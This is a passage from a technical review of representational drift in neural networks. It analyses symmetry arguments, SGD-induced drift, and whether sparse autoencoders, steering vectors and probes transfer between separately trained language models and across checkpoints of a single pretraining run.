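for any rotation R. With γ = 0.19, the output is 0.81x for every R, but the hidden vector is 0.9Rx, which turns with R. Each angle of rotation gives one solution, and together these solutions form a circle in the eight-dimensional space of weights. In larger networks the circle becomes a surface with many dimensions.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the complete set of optimal solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer. They then took a random walk through this set, which changed the weights at every step but not the output. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of the walk rapidly lost accuracy.

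Braun and colleagues also found that keeping the weights small limits how the hidden layer can change. If the network only has to give the right outputs, its hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement, and the team chose one in which the vectors for a task's items formed the shape of an elephant. Solutions with the smallest possible weights, which weight decay favours, differ only by a rotation, so a Procrustes map can convert one solution's hidden vectors into another's. Two solutions without this restriction may differ in geometry as well as coordinates.

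But Braun and colleagues constructed this walk without any training rule, so it shows that a network could move along the surface and break a decoder, not that training would cause this movement.

### Why the loss does not push along the surface

A simple argument suggests that training would not. Suppose that rotating the weights θ by any angle leaves the loss L unchanged, and let Mθ be the direction in which the weights start to move as the rotation begins. The loss has zero slope in that direction, so

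∇L(θ) · Mθ = 0

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, prove this for continuous linear symmetries in general. In the small network it holds for every training example separately, because rotation leaves each example's loss unchanged. It holds both on and off the surface of best solutions. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, add that even when steps are not infinitely small, each update of ordinary gradient descent is perpendicular to the symmetry direction at the point where the update starts.

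Gradient descent therefore never steps directly towards a rotated copy of the current network, but it can get there indirectly. The weights into and out of the hidden layer are a collection of vectors that all turn together under a rotation. With two hidden units, the equation above means that the turns of these vectors, each multiplied by the vector's squared length, add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a cancellation of angular momenta between layers. Now take two such vectors, a and b, that both start with length 1:

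| Move | Turn of a | Turn of b |
|---|---|---|
| Open the angle between them by 20° | −10° | +10° |
| Lengthen a to 2 | 0° | 0° |
| Close the angle by 20° | +4° | −16° |
| Shorten a to 1 | 0° | 0° |
| Total | −6° | −6° |

In the third move, a has a squared length of 4, so its turn of 4 degrees balances b's turn of 16. Every move satisfies the equation. At the end, both lengths and the angle between the vectors are back to their starting values, but the pair has rotated by 6 degrees. A falling cat turns over in the same way, by changing its shape in a loop while its total angular momentum stays at zero.

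Some other symmetries do restrict where training can end. In the two-weight model from the previous section, whose output is ab, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² at its starting value. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) examines a linear network with two 2×2 weight matrices, which has four independent symmetry directions but only three conserved quantities. The rotation has no corresponding conserved quantity, so none ties the hidden layer's final orientation to its initial one.

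### How training noise causes drift

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can produce such loops because each step uses different examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses the small linear network above with any number of inputs and at least as many hidden units. The analysis assumes that training has converged and continues on single examples from a fixed distribution, with weight decay and a small learning rate η.

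At a point on the surface, the gradients average to zero over all examples, but the gradient of a single example is usually not zero. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at every step, while an example restores only the directions it contains. In the network with two inputs, the example (2, 0) lengthens the hidden vector for the first input and shortens the one for the second. This step moves the weights off the surface at a right angle, as the equation requires. The gradient of the next example is then computed slightly off the surface, where the symmetry direction is slightly different, so it can have a small component parallel to the surface. That component is zero on the surface and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

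The average gradient then pulls the weights back towards the surface but does not correct movement along it. These uncorrected movements add up to a random walk in which all the hidden vectors rotate together. Without weight decay, this network would reproduce every example perfectly, every gradient would be zero, and the drift would stop.

Because drift needs this departure, it depends steeply on the learning rate. The average squared distance from the surface is proportional to η, and the squared length of a sideways step contributes another factor of η². For n independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov obtain a drift rate of

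D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where 2D is the average squared angle, in radians, by which a hidden vector turns per step. With three inputs and both η and γ at 0.1, a typical vector turns by about 6 degrees in 72,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same turn takes 72 million steps. Simulations agreed closely with the theory.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then presented one input more often than the rest. The network reproduces a frequent input more accurately, so each new presentation changes the weights less, and the average gradient corrects errors in that direction more strongly. When the frequent input makes up half of all examples, the length of its hidden vector has a tenth of the variance found for each other input. In their approximation for many inputs, its representation drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others. Slower drift for frequent inputs fits the recordings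 from the olfactory cortex but not those from the hippocampus.

The noise needed for drift can also come from sources other than weight decay. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), networks drifted because their inputs contained variation that they had learned to ignore. One network had fewer hidden units than inputs, so it could reproduce only the main directions of variation in the data. The remaining variation kept disturbing the weights, and the drift rate rose with its variance and number of dimensions. In a test on images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 20 numbers, widening the hidden layer first increased the drift and then reduced it to zero at 20 units, when the network could reproduce all the variation.

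Random noise added directly to the weights has a stronger effect, because part of it points along the surface from the start. In Pashakhanloo's model, such noise causes drift in proportion to η instead of η³, so this drift dominates unless the noise is very weak. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compares several kinds of injected noise in image-recognition networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced drift most like that recorded in mice.

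Most of these results concern rotation, which leaves the geometry intact. Pashakhanloo found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that encoded positions on a ring. Single units came to respond to different positions, while the dot products between hidden vectors stayed stable. But *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) reports that the dot products also drifted in small autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. In a network with 15 hidden units, the units' weights gradually collapsed onto four perpendicular directions, a change that no rotation can fully undo.

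### Larger steps, Adam and learned gains

Conserved quantities stay exactly constant only when training steps are infinitely small. In the two-weight model, a² − b² is 3.75 at the starting weights (2, 0.5). The single step of size 0.1 described earlier moves the weights to (1.95, 0.3) and lowers a² − b² to 3.7125. Nguyen and Montúfar saw similar changes in a language model during prolonged SGD with a constant step size. Some quantities that should have been conserved in the attention blocks gradually moved away from their starting values.

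A straight step that starts perpendicular to the rotation direction stays perpendicular to it throughout, so even a large step of plain gradient descent does not directly push the weights towards a rotated copy. Larger steps instead increase drift by carrying the weights further from the surface.

Adam removes this protection because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Suppose the loss depends only on the length of a vector of two weights, currently (3, 4), and falls as the vector gets shorter. The gradient points along the vector, so gradient descent shortens it without turning it. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient component. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the weights to (2.9, 3.9), which turns the vector by about 0.24 degrees. Adam can therefore push a network along a surface of equal loss without noise and without leaving the surface first. The drift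 rates above are for SGD and for simple learning rules modelled on the brain, and don't predict how large this effect would be.

The argument also requires an exact symmetry. A transformer with separate learned gains is symmetric only under rotations among coordinates whose gains are equal in every layer. Other rotations can change the loss, so even plain gradient descent can push the residual stream in those directions.

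### From converged networks to language models

All of these models of drift begin after training has converged, but a language model's loss is still falling at most checkpoints of a pretraining run. Its function is still changing, so the change in its vectors is learning under van der Veldt and colleagues' definition, perhaps with some drift mixed in. The drift rates also don't transfer easily, because developers usually lower the learning rate η during a run. If the drift rate were proportional to η³, a tenfold reduction in η would slow drift a thousandfold.

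Post-training changes a model's behaviour on purpose, but the definition of drift applies to one task at a time. If a fine-tuned model is as good at arithmetic as before, a lasting change in its vectors for arithmetic questions counts as drift, even though the model has learned something else. Van der Veldt and colleagues expect that such drift can occur when training on a new task includes examples of old ones, because later layers can then adjust to changes in earlier layers. Methods that freeze the weights used for old tasks, or penalise changes to them, should prevent it. Equal performance is a weaker condition than the identical outputs in Braun and colleagues' random walk, since two checkpoints can have the same accuracy while answering different questions correctly.

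## Measurements on separately trained models

The symmetry argument predicts that if two training runs start from independent random weights, their residual streams will have no common orientation. A rotation will turn one model's vectors into the other's only if both runs learn the same geometry, which the argument doesn't predict. Researchers can test both points on public models that differ only in their random seed.

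### One autoencoder on nine models

McCann used nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters each, trained separately on the same collection of text. At each of seven sites along the 512-coordinate residual stream, McCann trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features, then used the first model's autoencoder to reconstruct vectors from the other eight. The mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across sites, and was negative at every site from the output of the third block onwards. When McCann first aligned the vectors using a single Procrustes map for each pair of models and site, the mean rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

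Rotation may not account for the whole improvement. An output of the right size that had nothing to do with the input would score −1, so some other error must have contributed to the score of −2.11. A difference in means is a likely source, because an autoencoder adds constants that suit its own model's average vector. McCann subtracted the means before fitting the map, so the correction may remove an offset as well as a rotation.

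The scores after rotation are also easy to overrate, because explained variance compares an autoencoder's output only with its own input. A high score shows that the rotated vectors lie in the part of the space that the autoencoder can rebuild, but not that each text's vector has landed where the first model would put it. In a control that McCann ran on a small model described below, autoencoders rebuilt random Gaussian vectors with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 if the vectors had the right mean and covariance, although these vectors corresponded to no text. A map can therefore score well just by lining up the directions of high variance.

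McCann's comparison of individual features is a stricter test. McCann ran the same texts through two Pythia models, applied the same autoencoder to the activations of both, and correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in the other. Rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the site, to between 0.25 and 0.44. It also raised the share of features that correlated above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of what the features detect, but a description of a feature in one model would still often be wrong in another.

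### Steering vectors and shared weights

McCann also computed three steering vectors on the first Pythia model, for sentiment, a preference between names, and the size of numbers. Added unchanged to the other models, they altered the next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the first model, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence measures the size of a change in probabilities and not its direction, so it can't show that the effect was reversed. A reversal wouldn't be expected from a random rotation either, because the old vector would be almost perpendicular to the new model's corresponding direction, with a cosine of about 0.04 and either sign.

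As a remedy, McCann recommends rotating the steering vector before adding it. Neither the paper nor McCann's post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports a steering test after rotation, and the post lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

Shared output weights can keep a direction the same across separately trained models. The small model has 104,448 parameters and 64 coordinates, and it processes strings of three kinds of brackets. At every position it outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained one such model, then trained four more with its input and output weights copied and frozen. A steering vector for depth worked almost equally well in all of them, because the shared output weights read depth from a fixed direction. A vector that suppresses the signal for an invalid string needed about four times the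 dose. A third vector acted on a signal for closing brackets that the models use internally. At a dose that had no effect in its own model, it lowered accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

Autoencoders still failed at every internal site of these models until McCann rotated the vectors, so sharing the weights at both ends fixes only some directions. Models with a common geometry can also work differently inside. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and recorded the effect. Even after McCann aligned the weights, the effects predicted from one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in another, although the models' outputs were nearly identical.

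### Dictionaries that match too well

McCann reports another result that is hard to reconcile with random rotation. McCann compared the autoencoder decoder directions of different Pythia models without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the mean best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

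But a decoder has to rebuild the vectors of its own model. If those vectors are rotated, the directions that rebuild them should be rotated too. Under a uniformly random rotation, the second dictionary would therefore match the first no better than a set of random directions would. A single random pair has a cosine of about 0.04, but the largest of N such cosines in d dimensions is approximately

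√(2 ln N / d) = √(2 × 8.32 / 512) ≈ 0.18

for N = 4,096 candidates. Chance matches would thus have a cosine of roughly 0.2, far below 0.9.

A shared starting point could explain the difference. Programs often set the same random seed before each training run, so all the autoencoders may have begun with the same random dictionary. If training leaves each direction with a cosine of c to its starting direction, and the movements in two autoencoders are unrelated, the cosine between the two trained directions is about c². A value of 0.92 requires c to be about 0.96, so each direction has turned by only about 16 degrees. In that case the match would come from the shared start, not from similarities between the language models.

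Dictionaries can stay this close to where they began. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that the loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still near their random initial values. They then forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The restricted autoencoders explained as much variance as fully trained ones with ReLU units, the type McCann used, and only 6% less than unrestricted versions of their own type. They trained on 500 million tokens, whereas McCann's Pythia autoencoders had a sample of 65,536, so there is even less reason to expect McCann's directions to move far. McCann does not state whether the autoencoders shared a random start, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Retraining them from different starts would settle the question.

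Experiments that did vary the starting weights found much less agreement, even between autoencoders trained on the same language model. EleutherAI trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160m. It found that 53% of features were shared, meaning they had a partner with a cosine above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with ReLU units and a penalty on total activity were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. McCann's dictionaries came from different language models, yet they appear to agree better than two dictionaries from the same model.

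Disagreement between feature lists is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears when they retrain an autoencoder. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next token. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text and have little effect individually, but several of them together often span a subspace that does reappear. Each training run arrives at a different set of axes for that subspace, as in the small linear networks with a circle of equivalent solutions. Anyone comparing features between two model versions needs a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same version.

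### Whether the rotations are uniformly random

McCann's strongest claim is that the map R between two Pythia models behaves like a uniform draw from all rotations. The post asks readers to examine this claim above all others. Part of the evidence is the distance of R from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. For any rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where tr R, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a uniformly random rotation averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the distance should be close to √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann measured a mean of 31.99, and 80% of the values lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

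The measurement is consistent with a random rotation, but many other rotations would pass the same test. For example, a permutation that moves each coordinate to the next position, and the last to the first, has only zeros on its diagonal, so its distance is exactly 32. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R, which for a rotation lie on a circle, with those of simulated random rotations and found no difference. This permutation would pass that test too, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. Eigenvalues stay the same when R is described in other axes, so they cannot show whether R maps a particular set of axes onto itself.

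The reported p-value of 1.000 adds little because the statistical test assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced more evenly than independent draws. McCann's per-pair discrepancies were at most 0.0104, while 512 independent draws would typically give about 0.04.

A separate test rules out a plain reordering of axes. The nearest permutation was a distance of 29.6 from R, only about 7% closer than the identity and about as close as expected for a random matrix.

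The distance from the identity can also be misleading because the Procrustes map is poorly determined in directions where the vectors hardly vary. The formula R = UVᵀ drops the singular values in Σ, which measure how strongly the data support each pair of directions. A direction that is almost all noise therefore has as much weight in R as one that carries most of the signal.

The fitted map can be far from the identity even when two versions have identical coordinates. Suppose their vectors vary appreciably in only 50 of 512 dimensions, and each version has its own faint noise in the other 462. The map will leave the 50 directions unchanged and rotate the rest more or less at random. Its trace will be about 50, so its distance from the identity will be √(1,024 − 100) ≈ 30.4, or 95% of the value for a random rotation. A probe that reads one of the 50 directions would still work perfectly.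 For the Pythia models, the failed reconstructions are better evidence of a real change of coordinates than the distance is, because reconstruction error comes mostly from high-variance directions.

The bracket models depart from uniform rotation more clearly. McCann trained five that shared no trained weights, found distances between 10.80 and 11.25, and described these as within 5% of the predicted 11.31. But a distance of 10.80 in 64 dimensions implies a trace of 5.7, which is more than five standard deviations above zero. This is probably because every model receives, in six dimensions, the same fixed signal for a token's position, which constrains part of the basis.

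Singh proved that Adam does not treat all rotations alike, which is the main reason to doubt exact uniformity in ordinary language models. Separately trained models could therefore develop similar axes in a different order and with different signs.

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the orientation is uniformly random. They recorded models' responses to 627 sentences and matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. They then measured the correlation on sentences left out of the matching, and repeated the procedure after rotating one model at random. The correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after the rotation, and it fell in all 12 pairs of models. If the orientation were already uniformly random, the rotation would have made no difference on average. For two Pythia-160M models with different seeds, the correlation started higher, at 0.30,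 and fell by a similar amount. Uniform rotation is therefore a good approximation but not exactly right, and the structure that follows the axes is too small to make an old probe usable.

### Two generations of Qwen

Developers who replace a model usually change more than the random seed. Sweeney compared Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map between the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, using 70,656 token vectors from three layers with each coordinate standardized. Sweeney then tested the maps on another 70,656 vectors and scored them by R², the share of variation that a map predicts.

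| Map between the two generations | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Leave every coordinate in place | −0.971 |
| Reorder the coordinates | −0.742 |
| Reorder them and flip signs | −0.722 |
| Rotate | 0.146 |
| Any linear map, fitted with a penalty on large weights | 0.467 |

These values measure how closely each token's predicted vector matches the other model's vector, which McCann's reconstruction scores do not. If the two sets of vectors have the same total variance, a map that preserves length has R² = 2c − 1, where c is the overall cosine between predicted and actual vectors. The first row then corresponds to a cosine of 0.01, so the old coordinates are useless. Reordering them and flipping signs raises the cosine only to 0.14. A rotation raises it to 0.57, which is substantial agreement across thousands of different contexts. The rotation's R² is low partly because a rotation cannot shrink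 its predictions to compensate for its errors. Multiplying them by 0.57 would raise R² to about 0.33. The general linear map still does better, which suggests that the two generations differ by some stretching as well as rotation.

Sweeney then looked for single coordinates that do correspond. A pair counted as stable only if matching selected the same partner and sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and short programs. Between the Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) passed. Between those with 1.5 billion, 15 of 1,536 (about 1%) passed after a further check on a second set of encyclopedia text. Two separate TinyLlama runs had 10 stable pairs among 2,048 coordinates (0.5%).

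These few pairs seem to be real. Sweeney raised one coordinate in the smaller Qwen2 model by eight standard deviations, changed its partner in Qwen2.5 by a matching amount, and compared the shifts in output scores. Over all 28 pairs, the shifts had a correlation of 0.179. For the ten pairs with opposite signs, the correlation was 0.185, but it dropped to −0.010 when Sweeney ignored the sign. Spreading the change over all 896 coordinates, using the best rotation fitted at that layer, gave a correlation of 0.193 for the 28 pairs, only slightly higher than changing the single partner. A random rotation would spread each coordinate so thinly that one partner could reproduce very little of the effect. The pairs are therefore an exception to random orientation, but partners have only loosely similar roles, since the correlation is below 0.2.

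The map as a whole shows the same slight preference for axes. Sweeney scored how close a fitted rotation is to a signed permutation, where 1 is an exact match. The score between Qwen2-1.5B and a descendant of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.110, against 0.088 for the null case, so a list of important neurons from one generation is almost useless for the next.

### How much geometry separate models share

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that all capable models are approaching one common geometry, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it, models learn surprisingly similar representations even if they differ in architecture, training data, objective and type of input, and the similarity might come from the world that the data describe. In the strong form, better models should also be more alike.

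According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, models that perform better have more similar representations only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours. This measure takes the few items closest to a given item in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Rotation doesn't change the result, and neither does any distortion that keeps the same items closest. Two models could place the same paraphrases closest to every sentence but differ in how far apart they place medicine and law.

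Measures of the whole geometry have a different problem: they can report agreement where there is none. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d independent coordinates and n texts, linear CKA is about

d / (d + n)

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, that gives 0.80. Real vectors concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still grows with the width of the model. Researchers add a second bias when they compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

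*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both effects by measuring what chance alone would produce, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of calibration. The method shuffles the items in the second model so that each vector has the wrong partner, then recomputes the scores for all pairs of layers and again picks the highest. Repeating this gives a chance level, which becomes the zero of the corrected scale. After the correction, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found little evidence of convergence in the global geometry, but agreement between local neighbourhoods remained significant. This weakens the case for a universal geometry, although comparing models of different kinds is a harder test than comparing two runs of the same architecture.

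Separately trained language models may agree mostly in the directions in which their representations vary most. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits Procrustes maps between models that were each trained on a single language. At one middle layer, the remaining error was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target vectors, so the rotation accounted for only 14% to 38% of the targets' squared length, about as little as between the Qwen generations. But 93% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions in which the target varied most, and about 70% lay outside the top 50. The rotation still matched texts well enough for retrieval, and neither a more general linear map nor a small neural network improved on it. The paper concludes that the error is mostly harmless, which may be true for retrieval, but a probe for a rare property can depend on a direction that contributes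 little to the total variance.

Other experiments test whether shared geometry matters to the models' computations. Theus and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of two models. If the models use different coordinates, the weights in between are a meaningless mixture and the loss rises sharply. After aligning the residual streams with a rotation and matching MLP units and attention heads, they found paths between separately trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss. Sweeney ran a similar test on two models with 10 million parameters, using only reorderings and sign flips. The peak rise in loss fell from 1.68 to 0.42, so the axes correspond to a useful degree in these small models.

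Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, compared models of different sizes. They fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the internal vectors of Gemma 2B to those of Gemma 9B, then used it to translate steering vectors. A translated vector for dogs, for example, made the larger model bring up dogs in an unrelated passage. The map's success shows that the two models arrange some concepts in linearly related ways, but distances and angles may still differ between the models because the map could stretch the space.

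The measurements support a shared geometry mainly in the directions where models' vectors vary most, with looser agreement elsewhere. This fits Bakker and Louizos's mixed results with anchor texts. The coordinates are almost entirely specific to each run, so a direction or threshold from one run needs a map before it can be reused on another. A map that matches most of the variance still needs to be tested on the property the probe is supposed to detect.

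## Measurements across checkpoints of one pretraining run

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates because each run starts from its own random weights. Within one run, each checkpoint starts from the coordinates of the one before, and a single update changes the vectors very little. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bounds that change by the learning rate times two constants, one for the size of the gradient and one for how strongly the vectors respond to the weights. But small changes can add up. For example, a vector that turned a thousandth of a degree per step, always in the same direction, would turn 140 degrees over 140,000 steps.

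### What public checkpoints can show

Xu and colleagues list the model families with public intermediate checkpoints. The list includes Pythia, the first OLMo models, with about 1,450 checkpoints, and BLOOM, with 21. It does not include Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Pythia's checkpoints are densest at the start, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Researchers can run the same texts through any two checkpoints from one run, which share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training recipe.

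Checkpoints from one run usually differ in ability. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested whether Pythia-1B prefers verbs that agree with their subjects. Its accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens of training, around step 64, to above 90% at 4 billion tokens, around step 2,000. If a frozen probe trained on an earlier checkpoint in that interval fails on a later one, the coordinates may have moved, or the earlier model may not yet have learned the property.

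Two checkpoints from a plateau in accuracy make a cleaner comparison. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but Bayazit and colleagues found that the middle-layer vectors kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. For this task, the change fits the definition of representational drift, although the model was still learning other things.

A model's internal vectors can also encode a property before its answers reflect it. In *Learning to Read Out*, linear probes on the final hidden vectors of Pythia-6.9B separated singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance, because the unembedding did not yet use the direction that separates singular from plural. Two checkpoints that behave differently may therefore contain the same information about a property.

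### An early and a late checkpoint of Pythia

McCann compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run. A sparse autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.907 within one checkpoint, but −0.86 when applied unchanged to the other, even though both came from the same run. A Procrustes map between the checkpoints raised the cross-checkpoint score to 0.73.

A rotation only partly restored the score here, but between the final checkpoints of separate Pythia-70m runs it restored the mean score to at least 0.85. By this measure, two runs at the same stage share more geometry than early and late checkpoints of the same run. That makes sense if the model learned new features after step 3,000, which is only 2% of the way through training. A rotation can move the old dictionary's directions, but it can't add directions for features the model learned later.

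This measurement compares one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one small model, as McCann acknowledges. Measurements across many steps and layers could look quite different.

### How far the axes turned

The fitted rotation R was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity, against about 32 for a random rotation. McCann concludes that drift within a run covers about half the volume of possible rotations. The distance does not support that reading. Solving the earlier formula for the trace gives

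tr R = d − ‖R − I‖² / 2 = 512 − 16.81² / 2 ≈ 371

Each diagonal entry of R is the cosine between one axis and its rotated copy. The trace is 371, so the mean cosine is 371/512 ≈ 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. The trace of a random rotation is nearly always within a few units of zero, so only a vanishingly small share of rotations are this close to the identity.

Even with the right conversion, the distance is a weak measure. McCann also compared steps 30,000 and 58,000 of the small bracket model. An unchanged autoencoder scored between 0.90 and 0.95 at all seven sites, and a Procrustes map raised this to between 0.98 and 0.999. But the distance was 10.4 at the input, close to the random value of 11.31, and fell to about 3 at the late sites. The same conversion gives mean angles of about 81 and 21 degrees.

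McCann takes this to mean that drift is concentrated at the input, but if the coordinates there had turned by 81 degrees, the unchanged autoencoder should have failed. A simpler explanation is that the Procrustes map is poorly determined there, as it is wherever vectors hardly vary. The model has nine meaningful tokens and a fixed six-dimensional position signal, so its input vectors can fill at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions. If R left those 15 dimensions unchanged and rotated the rest at random, the distance would be about √(128 − 30) ≈ 9.9, not far from the measured value.

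The old tool works at the small model's input, where the axes seem to turn by 81 degrees, but fails in Pythia, where they turn by only 44 degrees, so a larger distance does not reliably mean that the tool will fail. The distance also does not measure changes in the mean or length of the vectors, and McCann does not report how much such changes contributed to the failure in Pythia.

A rotation fitted to the whole vocabulary can misalign a direction that has stayed in place. In one test in *Learning to Read Out*, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 chose the right verb for 80.0% of sentences. Swapping in the final checkpoint's unembedding without rotation raised this to 92.5%, so the final direction for telling "are" from "is" already worked on the early vectors. Rotating the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible over the whole vocabulary lowered accuracy to 56.6%.

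The same kind of swap can show more than a change of coordinates. On ordinary text, the step-1,000 unembedding predicted better from the step-256 vectors than the step-256 unembedding did, lowering the loss by 1.50 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss). Later unembeddings kept an advantage after alignment, so they had learned something the early one lacked.

### Probes trained early and used late

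In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested how long probes keep working as pretraining continues. Their probes predict whether a checkpoint will answer a question correctly, so developers don't have to generate answers at every checkpoint. The questions came from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The training label for each question was the share of eight sampled answers that were right. To compute AUROC, they counted a question as a success if at least half of its answers were right.

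The Submodel probe, one of two designs compared, is a small transformer that runs alongside the language model without changing its computation. Each of the probe's layers takes the hidden vectors from one layer of the language model, converts them with a learned matrix and adds them to its own running vectors. A final linear layer turns the result into a probability.

The LoRA probe instead changes that computation by adding a small correction AB to a weight matrix W, so that the layer computes (W + AB)x. The correction is trained so that the model outputs a probability of success instead of text. Applying the probe to a later checkpoint adds the old AB to new weights.

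| Probe and model | Trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint | Newer probe at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo-3-7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| LoRA, OLMo-3-7B | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Submodel, Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

The newer OLMo probes come from step 1,400,000 and the newer Apertus probe from the last checkpoint. An old Submodel probe scores only 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC lower than a new one. The pattern also held in OLMo-3-32B, where at step 656,000 a probe from step 100,000 scored 0.747 and one from step 600,000 scored 0.757.

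Liu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the LoRA correction fits one particular set of weights and becomes obsolete as those weights change, while the Submodel reads hidden vectors, which they expect to change more smoothly. This is plausible, but the hidden vectors come from the same changing weights. Accumulating errors could also explain the difference. Each corrected layer passes its output to the next, so a correction that no longer fits disturbs the input of every later correction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

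The Submodel result suggests that coordinates were fairly stable over these intervals. Its conversion matrices take vectors in the coordinates of step 200,000 as input, so they would have picked up almost no signal if the stream had been randomly rotated. This is consistent with the failure in Pythia, because the earliest OLMo and Apertus probes come from about 15% of the way through training, while step 3,000 of Pythia is at 2%.

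It is less clear that the probe measures a checkpoint's ability. Questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the next, so a probe can rank them well by recognising which ones are difficult. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this is happening. When they added strong random noise to the weights of an OLMo-3-7B checkpoint, its average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The AUROC of the probe trained on that checkpoint barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.760.

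The predicted probabilities also became less accurate, even though the ranking stayed good. For the Apertus probe from step 400,000, the mean squared error rose from 0.080 at its own checkpoint to 0.138 at the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using an old probe and the rest from a harder prediction task. Anyone who uses a fixed cutoff would need to check it again.

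The study provides little evidence about the linear probes that most monitors use. A linear version averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was trained on, and Liu and colleagues report forward transfer only for the other two designs.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A frozen probe can show that a model's representation of a property changed between checkpoints, but not how it changed. The property may have moved to a new direction, or the model may have formed new features. Training a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint does not distinguish these cases, because two autoencoders often learn different features even from the same model. A crosscoder trains one dictionary on several checkpoints at once, so there is no need to match features between separate dictionaries.

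Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Let aₖ(x) be the vector that checkpoint k gives to a token x. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from all the checkpoints together and then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector with a separate decoder:

f(x) = σ(E₁a₁(x) + … + E₃₂a₃₂(x) + b)

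âₖ(x) = Dₖ f(x) + cₖ

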